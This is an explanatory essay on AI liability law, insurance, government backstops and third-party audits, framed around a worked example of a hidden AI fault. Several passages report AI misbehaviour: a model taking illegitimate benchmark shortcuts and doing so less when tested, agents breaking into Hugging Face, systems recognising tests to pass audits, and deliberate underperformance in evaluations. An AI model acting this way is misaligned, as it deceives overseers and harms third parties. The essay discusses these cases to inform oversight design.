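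The directive's rules on evidence address the problem of proof. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

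These rules could make a large difference to a wealthy developer. In the worked example, a developer that could pay the full $50bn would buy the true fix once the chance of tracing rose above 38%, even without punitive damages. The developer with $10bn would not buy it even if proof were certain. The rules help only victims who already suspect a particular product, since a court can't order disclosure from a company that nobody has sued.

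Coverage is also limited to claims by individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. A business whose records an AI agent destroyed would have to rely on national negligence law. The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which De Chiara and colleagues describe as introducing a presumption of fault for a broad range of damage.

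Producers also keep a defence that is well suited to hidden failures. A company escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have known, so a developer can't rely on its own failure to look. But if no existing method would have exposed the fault, the victim may bear the loss even after tracing the harm to that fault. Member states can remove this defence for certain kinds of product, so who bears the loss may depend on the country where the victim sues.

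## Insurance and government backstops

A court can order the developer in the worked example to pay for $50bn of harm, but it can't collect more than the $10bn the developer has. Insurance could cover the remaining $40bn. It could also make the developer more careful before an accident, because an insured developer pays premiums towards the possible harm every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

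Both effects depend on liability. If nobody can sue a developer, its insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to check how safe the system is. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), which comments on a draft state report, criticises the draft for suggesting that insurance without liability could make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

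Insurance can also make accidents more likely through moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. For example, a driver with full theft cover might stop locking the car.

### Premiums in the worked example

The hidden failure has a 1% chance each year of doing $50bn of harm, and victims trace it to the developer 25% of the time. An insurer that covers the full $50bn therefore expects to pay

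1% × 25% × $50bn = $125m

a year. That is the fair premium, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. The developer wouldn't buy this policy by choice, because without it the developer expects to pay only $25m a year in damages. The other $100m buys protection for the victims, so a government would have to make the cover compulsory.

Suppose a government does so, and the insurer can't tell a cosmetic fix from a true one. The insurer charges $125m for either, and the developer keeps the cosmetic fix. Insurance has made the true fix less attractive, because an uninsured developer would save $25m in expected damages by removing the fault, while an insured one saves nothing. Victims who trace the harm now collect $50bn instead of $10bn, but the disaster is just as likely as before.

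An insurer that can tell the two fixes apart would charge no premium after the true fix. That would save the developer $125m, but the true fix costs $190m more than the cosmetic one, so the developer still wouldn't buy it. The premium is too low because the insurer pays only for harm that somebody traces. A damages multiplier, which raises awards to make up for untraced cases, would correct this. If courts multiplied damages by four and the insurer covered the whole $200bn award, the premium would be $500m. Doubling damages would also be enough, because the $250m premium would still exceed the extra $190m for the true fix.

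| Arrangement | Yearly cost with cosmetic fix | Yearly cost with true fix | Which fix the developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $35m | $200m | Cosmetic |
| $50bn cover, insurer can't tell the fixes apart | $135m | $325m | Cosmetic |
| $50bn cover, insurer can tell | $135m | $200m | Cosmetic |
| Same, with damages multiplied by four but the extra uninsured | $160m | $200m | Cosmetic |
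| $200bn cover, including the multiplied damages | $510m | $200m | True |

Whether an insurer may pay multiplied damages depends on where the developer is sued. American courts would usually treat the extra amount as punitive damages. California and New York generally don't let insurers pay punitive damages for a policyholder's own misconduct, because they hold that the punishment should fall on the wrongdoer, but many other states allow it. Where the extra amount is uninsurable, the developer has to pay it from its own $10bn, and it adds only $25m to the developer's expected payment, as the fourth row shows. A legislature could define the multiplier as a correction for untraced harm and let insurers cover it.

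However, nobody sells $200bn of cover. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20bn of commercial cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

An insurer also benefits from fewer claims, even if the harm stays the same. If the cosmetic fix lowers the chance of harm being traced to the developer from 25% to 10%, the fair premium for $50bn of cover falls from $125m to $50m. An insurer could therefore charge a developer less for hiding a fault, even if it knew the fault was still there.

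### Insurers as regulators

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurers can act as private regulators. They can inspect a client, charge more for risky conduct, insist on precautions or refuse cover. In his framework, insurance reduces harm if the client had poor incentives to begin with and the insurer's efforts to correct them outweigh the moral hazard of being insured.

Several features of the AI industry can discourage developers from investing enough in safety. Safety research is expensive upfront, and competitors can copy the results. Start-ups that are losing money worry more about falling behind than about a rare lawsuit. One company's disaster would damage every other company's reputation. Founders tend to be overconfident, and the company most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A developer may also expect the government to rescue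 it or pay for the clean-up, which economists call charity hazard.

Trout had earlier treated the inability to pay as the main problem, but he came to think that the other distortions matter at least as much for the largest companies. He guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. The worked example also suggests that money alone isn't enough, since even a developer with $50bn leaves the fault unfixed.

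Insurers have some advantages in dealing with these problems. An insurer that covers several competing developers has no stake in which of them wins, and it can pay for safety research that benefits all of them. Insurers are also used to planning for rare disasters, partly because regulators require it. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with 99.5% confidence. But that standard may be too low for a hidden failure. A traced disaster in the worked example has a 0.25% chance of happening in a given year, so an insurer could meet the European standard and still be unable to pay.

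Insurers in other industries have a mixed record of reducing harm. Trout cites studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes led to more of it, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced accidents. Insurers make more effort to prevent losses when a single policy is large, especially when its limit is above roughly $100m, because they can't wait for losses and learn from them. They also do better when they specialise in one industry. Most of the successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, who benefit directly when losses fall.

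Insurers have struggled with harm that takes years to appear. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s sued decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed and it was too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour. Insurers would face a milder version of the same problem if an AI system wrote code today with a security hole that an intruder found in three years.

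### A narrow mandate

Trout warns against requiring every AI company to buy a modest policy covering all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the business, put little work into each client and exclude catastrophes where they could. The biggest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and provide no independent check on it.

Mark Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* gives another reason to avoid broad liability cover, which is that many victims already have health insurance or similar policies. Liability insurance covers the same injuries again, and customers pay for it through higher prices. Strict liability could therefore cost the people it protects more than its safety benefit is worth. The objection is weaker for a $50bn disaster, which could exhaust the victims' own policies. Relying on those policies also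 has a drawback, since a victim's health insurer has no influence over a developer's engineers.

Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to buy cover, and only for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each policy would have to provide at least about $2bn of cover, and it couldn't come from a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. He expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover somewhere above $500m. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own jointly. If they didn't, it would make insurers form a joint pool and charge the developers higher premiums.

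A $2bn policy would cover only 4% of the losses from the disaster in the worked example. The fair premium is 1% × 25% × $2bn, or $5m a year, so a discount for removing the fault would barely matter to the developer. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover. At 10%, a $2bn policy would cost $200m a year, and waiving that premium after a true fix would be just enough to persuade the developer to pay for the fix. A mutual is attractive partly because it would charge less, but waiving a lower premium would not be enough.

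A mutual would therefore have to rely on its power to refuse cover. Since the developer can't operate without a policy, the mutual could demand the true fix as a condition, provided it could recognise one. Whether it would want to is less clear, because the fault costs its members much less than $190m a year in payouts and damages. Their shared reputation could tip the balance. If a traced disaster also cost the members more than about $64bn in lost profit, removing the fault would be worth the money to them as a group:

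1% × 25% × ($2bn + $10bn + $64bn) = $190m

Losses of that size are conceivable in an industry where one company is seeking a valuation of $1.4tn. The mutual would then have good reason to protect the public, mostly because doing so would protect its members' sales.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) uses nuclear power as its main precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint pool, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums according to what its engineers find. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, accepts only operators that belong to an industry body that inspects and grades plants. The paper adds that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

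The precedent has weaknesses, some of which Trout acknowledges. The Three Mile Island accident happened even though the joint pool already insured the plant's operator, and the industry created its inspection body and the mutual only afterwards. The mutual mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants and the cost of replacing lost power. Operators have their own reasons to prevent those losses, whereas an AI mutual would insure harm to third parties.

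### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that AI insurers will do much to improve safety, because cyber insurers have tried to do the same for more than two decades, with poor results.

Companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks quiet, so early cyber insurers had little data on how often those attacks happened or what they cost. Insurers didn't expect the surge in claims when attackers turned to ransomware, locking victims' files and demanding payment. They then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. AI incidents are often just as private, and a victim may never learn that the attacker used an AI system.

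Insurers also found it hard to judge how well a client protected itself. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and were reluctant to ask for more because a client could switch to an insurer that asked for less. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often got no discount. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions worked. Some of the lawyers they hired after an attack discouraged anyone from recording what had gone wrong, in case the record helped someone sue.

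Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that AI insurers may help clients limit their liability without reducing the danger. They expect insurance to work better for visible, frequent accidents such as self-driving car crashes. For less visible risks, they prefer laws that make companies report risks and incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

Trout agrees with much of this, including the need for disclosure, but replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously and require multi-factor authentication. He also thinks data about AI will be easier to collect than data about early nuclear plants was, because an insurer can test an AI system cheaply by trying to make it misbehave.

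That last argument is weakest for hidden failures. Fable 5.2 took about a fifth as many illegitimate shortcuts after peralice told it about the benchmark, so an insurer that based its premium on that test would charge about a fifth of what the risk warranted. A developer could pass the insurer's tests with a cosmetic fix and receive the discount meant for a real one.

Trout also defends crude premiums, arguing that even a premium based on revenue or number of users discourages excessive growth, because a developer that expands pays more. This is true, but such a premium, like the charge on AI capacity discussed earlier, gives a developer no reason to remove a fault.

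The liability rule also affects insurers' incentives. Trout notes that under negligence, an insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping the usual standard of care low. It would help careless clients meet that standard but might oppose research showing that everybody should do more. He therefore prefers strict liability for catastrophes, which leaves the insurer less to gain from legal manoeuvres. Even under strict liability, the insurer would gain if the harm became harder to trace.

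### The market in late 2026

The cover Trout wants doesn't exist. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it isn't available. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50m, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Specialist insurers put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. Those insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates, and a potential liability is much larger than an expected loss. Even so, Munich Re's policy would pay at most a thousandth of the harm in the worked example.

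Smaller companies have more choice of insurance. In March, Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a policy for small and medium businesses that covers injuries and property damage caused by AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. QBE, another insurer, covers some fines under the European Union's AI Act if the client can show that it follows the Act's governance rules.

Some large insurers are preparing to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to do so. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January Verisk, which writes the standard wording for most American commercial insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering others for AI agents.

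Most existing policies don't mention AI at all. Insurers call this silent cover, and the broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk. The insurer may never have charged for the risk, and the client can't be sure of being paid, though American courts tend to read unclear wording in the client's favour. An AI exclusion would end the uncertainty by leaving the client without cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, negotiates on behalf of clients. It called such exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

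*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, explains how existing insurance policies might apply after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The victim's cyber policy would probably pay, because such policies usually cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The developer's cyber policy wouldn't automatically cover an attack on somebody else, and its professional liability policy would generally require proof that the company itself did something wrong. Many policies also exclude deliberate acts, and courts haven't settled whether an AI agent's apparently deliberate attack counts as a deliberate act by the company.

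The victim's insurer would often pay first, and it could recover the money from the developer only if it could trace and prove the harm. According to an article in the National Law Review, responsibility may also be split between a developer, a testing contractor and a customer, whose insurance policies could all have the same gap.

The insurers' withdrawal may make AI safer where customers notice errors and would have to pay for them. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that companies without cover will demand better safety standards, as happened when nervous cyber insurers helped to spread multi-factor authentication. This pressure does little about a hidden failure that harms strangers, because a developer without insurance still expects to pay only $25m.

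David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could put pressure on executives. Under a voluntary industry agreement, companies are to set up internal controls. If staff reported a safety problem through those controls, he said, an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover the company's directors for lawsuits over it. Directors would then have a reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to prefer that staff not report them.

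### One fault, many claims

Insurers can usually cover large losses if the losses are independent. A company that insures 10,000 houses in different towns can predict its yearly claims quite well, since the houses won't all burn down together. Losses from AI systems are less independent because thousands of businesses may depend on the same model. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company. They worry about a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once.

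Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why finding more clients doesn't solve this. Let *q* be the chance of a common failure in a given period. As the number of clients grows, the variance of the average loss per client approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a common failure − average loss otherwise)²

Suppose an insurer's clients lose an average of $1,000 each in a normal year, but there is a 1% chance of a failure that hits them all at once and costs them an average of $1m each. The expected loss is about $11,000 per client. The standard deviation, which measures how far losses typically stray from the average, is about $99,000 per client, however many clients the insurer has. If 10,000 clients each faced a separate 1% risk instead, the standard deviation would be about $1,000 per client. An insurer facing a shared failure therefore has to limit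 its policies, pass some of the risk to other insurers, exclude that risk or rely on the government.

A dispute over whether harmful actions count as one event or many can also decide what the insurer pays. For example, a policy might have a per-event limit of $50m and a per-event deductible, the amount the client bears itself, of $1m. If an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions that cost $200,000 each, the total loss is $200m. The insurer pays $50m if the actions count as one event. If they count as 1,000 events, it pays nothing, because each loss is smaller than the deductible.

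Xu and colleagues also propose setting premiums from detailed logs of what an agent does for a particular customer, since the same model is much riskier when it can move money than when it can only read files. In a simulated set of clients, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The researchers generated the simulated losses from their own rules because insurers don't yet have enough real claims. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, using the logs to decide when to intervene reduced the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Such logs would help insurers price problems that show up in an agent's actions, but not faults that haven't yet affected those actions.

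### How nuclear liability works

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear plants on their own. The scheme it created for catastrophic nuclear accidents now has two layers of coverage, both funded by the industry.

The operator of a large reactor site must buy $500m of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158m per reactor, paid at no more than about $25m a year. With about 95 reactors and a 5% surcharge the Act allows, the two layers total roughly $16bn. No accident has reached the second layer.

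The industry's liability ends there. If the harm is greater, Congress has promised to consider further compensation, which it could fund from the industry or from taxpayers. Victims would bear the rest until Congress acted. The government originally provided its own layer of coverage, but phased it out over concern that operators would rely on public money.

The second layer does little to reward care. Each reactor's owner owes the same amount whatever its safety record, and pays only after an accident at one of the reactors. Trout points out that this arrangement, which Congress added in 1975, didn't lead the operators to supervise one another. They began supervising one another after Three Mile Island.

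Copying the scheme for AI could even weaken a developer's incentives. A pool of $16bn would leave $34bn of the harm in the worked example unpaid. If ten developers funded the pool equally and owed nothing more, the one responsible for the harm would pay $1.6bn instead of $10bn. Its expected payment would fall from $25m to $4m a year, and the public would depend on inspectors and regulators to make up for the weaker incentive. Victims of a hidden AI failure, unlike those of a nuclear accident, may also never learn whose system harmed them.

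### Who pays the last dollar

Some industry officials want the US government to provide a liability backstop for AI, meaning a promise to pay for losses above a certain level. The government agreed to share future terrorism losses in a similar way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5bn. Insurers had restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and construction projects had stalled because banks wouldn't lend without it.

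Suppose the government paid for everything above $20bn in the worked example. Taxpayers would pay the last dollar, and their expected cost would be

1% × 25% × $30bn = $75m a year

A free backstop wouldn't change the behaviour of a developer with $10bn, which couldn't have paid the covered costs anyway. It would matter more to a developer with $50bn, whose expected payment would fall from $125m to $50m. The richest developers, which could pay for the most harm themselves, would therefore receive the largest subsidy.

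The government could charge developers for the backstop. Trout has proposed premiums based on each developer's risk of causing disasters that private insurers can't cover, with the money going to safety work and similar purposes. This would be close to Pigou's tax on pollution. But Trout acknowledges that governments have struggled to set such prices. America's flood insurance programme has had pricing and financing problems, and the country's terrorism insurance programme charges only after an attack, at flat rates.

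Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) that if a developer can't pay the full damages for a catastrophe, the other leading developers would have to pay the remainder. If ten developers had $10bn each and one caused about $50bn in damage, that developer would pay its $10bn and the other nine would pay about $4.4bn each.

The other nine would expect to lose $100m a year between them because of this one fault, so they would have a reason to ask what their competitor was doing about it. But the ten companies together would expect to pay only $125m, which isn't enough to justify the true fix. Doubling the damages would be enough, and their combined $100bn could cover it. But paying would bankrupt all ten for one company's fault, so a court or legislature seems unlikely to go through with it. Trout doubts that shared liability alone would make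 competitors cooperate, because nuclear operators were slow to do so.

Catalini and colleagues, who model the growing cost of checking AI's work, expect developers to become insurers. Customers would pay for a guaranteed outcome, such as a correct tax return, and the company supplying the AI would pay if the result was wrong. This has an advantage over outside insurance because the developer usually knows more about its system than an insurer does. A guarantee that paid without a lawsuit could also avoid some of the difficulty of proof.

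If the disaster in the worked example hit only customers, and all of them could claim, the developer would expect to pay 1% × $10bn, or $100m a year. That is four times as much as before, but still too little to make the true fix worth buying. If outside insurance covered the rest of the $50bn in claims, the expected cost would rise to $500m a year and the fix would be worth buying. Without that insurance, customers would receive only 20% of what they were owed, because the fault would hit them all at once. People who aren't customers have no guarantee to claim on.

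The table compares these arrangements after a $50bn disaster that victims trace to a developer with $10bn.

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Who pays the last dollar | Not paid by developers or private insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | Developer, $10bn | Victims, their insurers or taxpayers | $40bn |
| Trout's minimum policy | Mutual, $2bn, and developer, $10bn | Victims, their insurers or taxpayers | $38bn |
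| The most cover a company can buy | Insurers, $20bn, and developer, $10bn | Victims, their insurers or taxpayers | $20bn |
| A pool the size of the nuclear one | Pool, $16bn | Victims, unless Congress acts | $34bn |
| A federal backstop above $20bn | Insurers, $20bn | Taxpayers | $30bn |
| Shared residual liability | Developer, $10bn | Nine competitors, $40bn | $0 |
| Developer's guarantee to customers | Developer, $10bn | Customers | $40bn |

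In the last column, "private insurers" means those covering the developer. The victims' own insurers may pay part of what is left.

In the 75% of cases where nobody traces the disaster, most of these arrangements pay nothing. A compensation fund could still pay, because payment doesn't depend on identifying the responsible company. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, financed partly by a tax on each barrel of oil, can pay to clean up a spill even when nobody knows whose oil it was. A similar levy on AI use could compensate people who can show that an AI system harmed them, even if nobody can identify which one. Trout considers such funds the worst kind of insurance for moral hazard, because a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

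## Audits and disclosure

Audits are meant to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, which could let a compensation fund charge the careful ones less. An auditor is an outsider who examines a developer's systems and working practices, usually with access to information the public doesn't have. Disclosure rules also help distinguish careful developers by requiring companies to report accidents and publish their safety plans, and by protecting employees who speak up.

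### What an audit has to achieve

An audit changes the developer's choice only if the auditors can tell a cosmetic fix from a true one and failing costs the developer something. In the worked example, the true fix costs $190m a year more than the cosmetic one and saves $25m in expected damages. Suppose auditors examine the system every year, failing 70% of cosmetic fixes and, wrongly, 5% of true ones. Buying the true fix then lowers the chance of failing by 65 percentage points, so it is worth buying only if failing costs more than

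($190m − $25m) / 0.65 = $254m

| Cosmetic fixes that auditors fail | True fixes they wrongly fail | A failed audit must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | $254m |
| 70% | 20% | $330m |
| 20% | 5% | $1.1bn |
| 5% | 5% | No amount is enough |

These are large sums, but a developer with $10bn could pay them. Damages alone would have to reach $76bn to have the same effect. The audit penalty can be about 300 times smaller because audits happen every year, while a traced disaster happens only once in 400 years on average.

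The penalty for failing an audit can be lost revenue instead of a fine. In the earlier example of ten developers, each developer's customers would pay $300m more a year for a system they knew was sound. If they paid this premium only for systems that had passed the better audit, the true fix would bring in an extra $195m a year on average (65% × $300m), which is enough to justify it. If the fault threatens only people other than the customers, the penalty has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator or an insurer that refuses cover.

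Now suppose the auditors catch only 20% of cosmetic fixes and the fine is $3m. The true fix saves the developer $450,000 a year in expected fines, far less than its extra cost. A developer that cares only about profit therefore buys the cosmetic fix and has an 80% chance of passing the audit. Its certificate shows only that the system appears safe. Even if half of all developers had bought the true fix for other reasons, 46% of the systems that passed would have the fault.

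### When the audited firm picks the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor known for being strict may lose clients to a lenient one. Even an honest auditor knows that a bad report could end the relationship.

Shopping around for auditors can weaken an audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer hires three auditors, each with an independent 70% chance of catching a cosmetic fix, and publishes only the best report. A cosmetic fix then fails only if all three auditors catch it, which happens 34% of the time. A true fix would almost never fail, but failing would have to cost the developer about $481m, instead of $254m, to deter a cosmetic fix.

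The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors need relevant degrees, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

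In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

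Under the old rules, auditors often reported that plants met pollution limits when they didn't. For particulates, a dangerous air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% above the limit and 19% in that band. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants had good reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten during the year before the study.

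The results also allow a rough estimate of the share of violations that auditors caught. Under the old rules, about 44% of readings were really over the limit and auditors reported about 16% as over, so they caught roughly 35% of violations. Under the new rules, they caught about 86%. This assumes that auditors rarely reported a compliant plant as over the limit. If AI auditors improved from 35% to 86% while still failing 5% of true fixes, a failed audit would need to cost the developer about $204m, down from $550m, to change its choice.

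Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, repeat visits or bonuses. False reporting didn't disappear. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

### Pollution readings and AI tests

AI developers have much the same conflict of interest as textile plants, and their audits are open to a similar form of cheating. Plants knew their audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on those days. An AI system that recognises a test can likewise behave more safely during it, without anybody at the company arranging this.

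The repeat visits used in Gujarat are much harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading with the same instrument to check whether the auditor told the truth. A second AI auditor can repeat the first one's tests, which would expose invented results or skipped work. But if the system recognises the tests, both auditors will get the same good result and report it honestly. The Gujarat reforms give auditors a reason to report honestly, but AI auditors also need tests that can reveal the fault.

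A simple game devised by Kovařík and colleagues shows how much such tests could achieve. An evaluator tests one copy of a system and, if it behaves, puts another copy to use. Suppose a misaligned system can't tell testing from use and misbehaves with probability *p* in either. The chance that it passes the test and then misbehaves the first time somebody uses it is

p × (1 − p)

which is never more than 25%. With ten tests, the most it can be is about 3.5%. If the system always recognises a test, it can pass all ten and then misbehave every time. Auditors therefore gain a great deal by making tests look like ordinary work and keeping them secret. This is the AI equivalent of an unannounced visit, but it is harder to arrange when the auditor works through an account that the developer set up.

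### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for AI audits. It proposes that outside auditors check the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable AI systems, and judge those companies' practices against laws and industry standards. It describes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors can see and how far they have to take the company's word. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates are projections made in January 2026.

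| Level | Usual length | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Systems outside the sample; undisclosed training | $1m or more | Early to mid-2026 |
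| 3 (high) | Years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend audits at the lowest level for all leading AI developers and, soon, at the second level for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as one of the first audits at the lowest level.

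At the lowest level, an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer may have a well-protected public product and a much riskier research model that outsiders never see. An audit of ChatGPT would have revealed little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since they were part of an internal experiment. A good result can also become misleading within days if the company gives the system a new tool or relaxes a filter. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but were programmed to reject them months later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit results to lapse when the system changes significantly.

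The higher levels are mainly better at catching a company that is hiding something, such as a fix its engineers know is cosmetic. But the company may not know about a hidden failure either. Even at the third level, auditors could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment methods. Auditors begin to address models that deliberately underperform in tests at the second level, where they get some access to a model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that AI systems were probably at least a few months away from the sophisticated planning needed to undermine an audit. Those few months have passed, so auditors should no longer rely on that estimate.

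Audits are limited more by a shortage of auditors and clients than by money. A $5m annual audit would cost 1% of the $500m in expected harm in the worked example. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most advanced AI. Financial auditors often treat getting 10% or 15% of their fees from one client as a threat to their independence, and a specialist AI auditor with six clients would almost certainly get more than that from at least one of them.

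Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up rubber-stamping. At the third level and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or sell AI insurance and could gain from more auditing, though they also propose strict limits on auditors' financial ties.

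### Letting private regulators compete

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators to oversee AI developers. A government would set a target outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target, and the government would supervise them and revoke the licences of those that failed.

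Private regulators would spare officials from having to know how to make an AI system safe. They could also pay more than a government can, which would help them hire experts away from AI companies, and they could change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law.

But competition for clients can also favour leniency. Auditors in Gujarat were licensed and faced the threat of losing their licences, yet false reporting was still routine. Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on the government catching bad regulators, which requires some of the expertise the government was supposed to do without. It wouldn't need as much, though, because it could recheck a sample of each private regulator's cases. Repeating one reading in five was part of a package of measures that worked in Gujarat.

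Outcomes are harder to measure when failures are hidden. A government can set a target for deaths per million miles driven by automated cars and count the deaths, but a regulator that did nothing about the hidden failure in the worked example would probably still have a perfect record after ten years. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by their methods, which would remove much of the flexibility that the market was supposed to provide.

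The small number of developers is another problem. If ten developers buy from four private regulators, losing one client could ruin a regulator, and revoking one licence could leave several developers with nobody to supervise them. Assigning regulators at random would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one, but it would also remove the competition for clients that is meant to drive innovation. A government could restore some of that competition by giving more cases to regulators whose earlier findings proved accurate.

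### Rules and promises so far

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, under a law called SB 315. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers that have more than $500m in yearly revenue and train very large models must be audited annually from 2028. The developer hires the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and its fee can't depend on the result. Those rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

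The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send it to state officials. The civil penalty is up to $1m for a first violation of the law and up to $3m for each later one. The maximum penalties for 80 violations would total $238m, which is less than the $254m needed in the worked example with quite good auditors. Most of the incentive would have to come from bad publicity.

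The auditor may not look for the fault. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks, which are plans that developers write themselves. A developer could follow its plan and still have a hidden failure that the plan didn't anticipate. But according to the bill's text, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, the plans must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models and from models that get around oversight. An auditor could therefore ask about experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

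The trade group NetChoice opposed the law, objecting in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that such audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. Brundage and colleagues largely agree about the lack of standards, but see it as a reason to develop them quickly. If Illinois has no standards by 2028, its auditors may rely on whatever is easiest to check, which is usually the paperwork.

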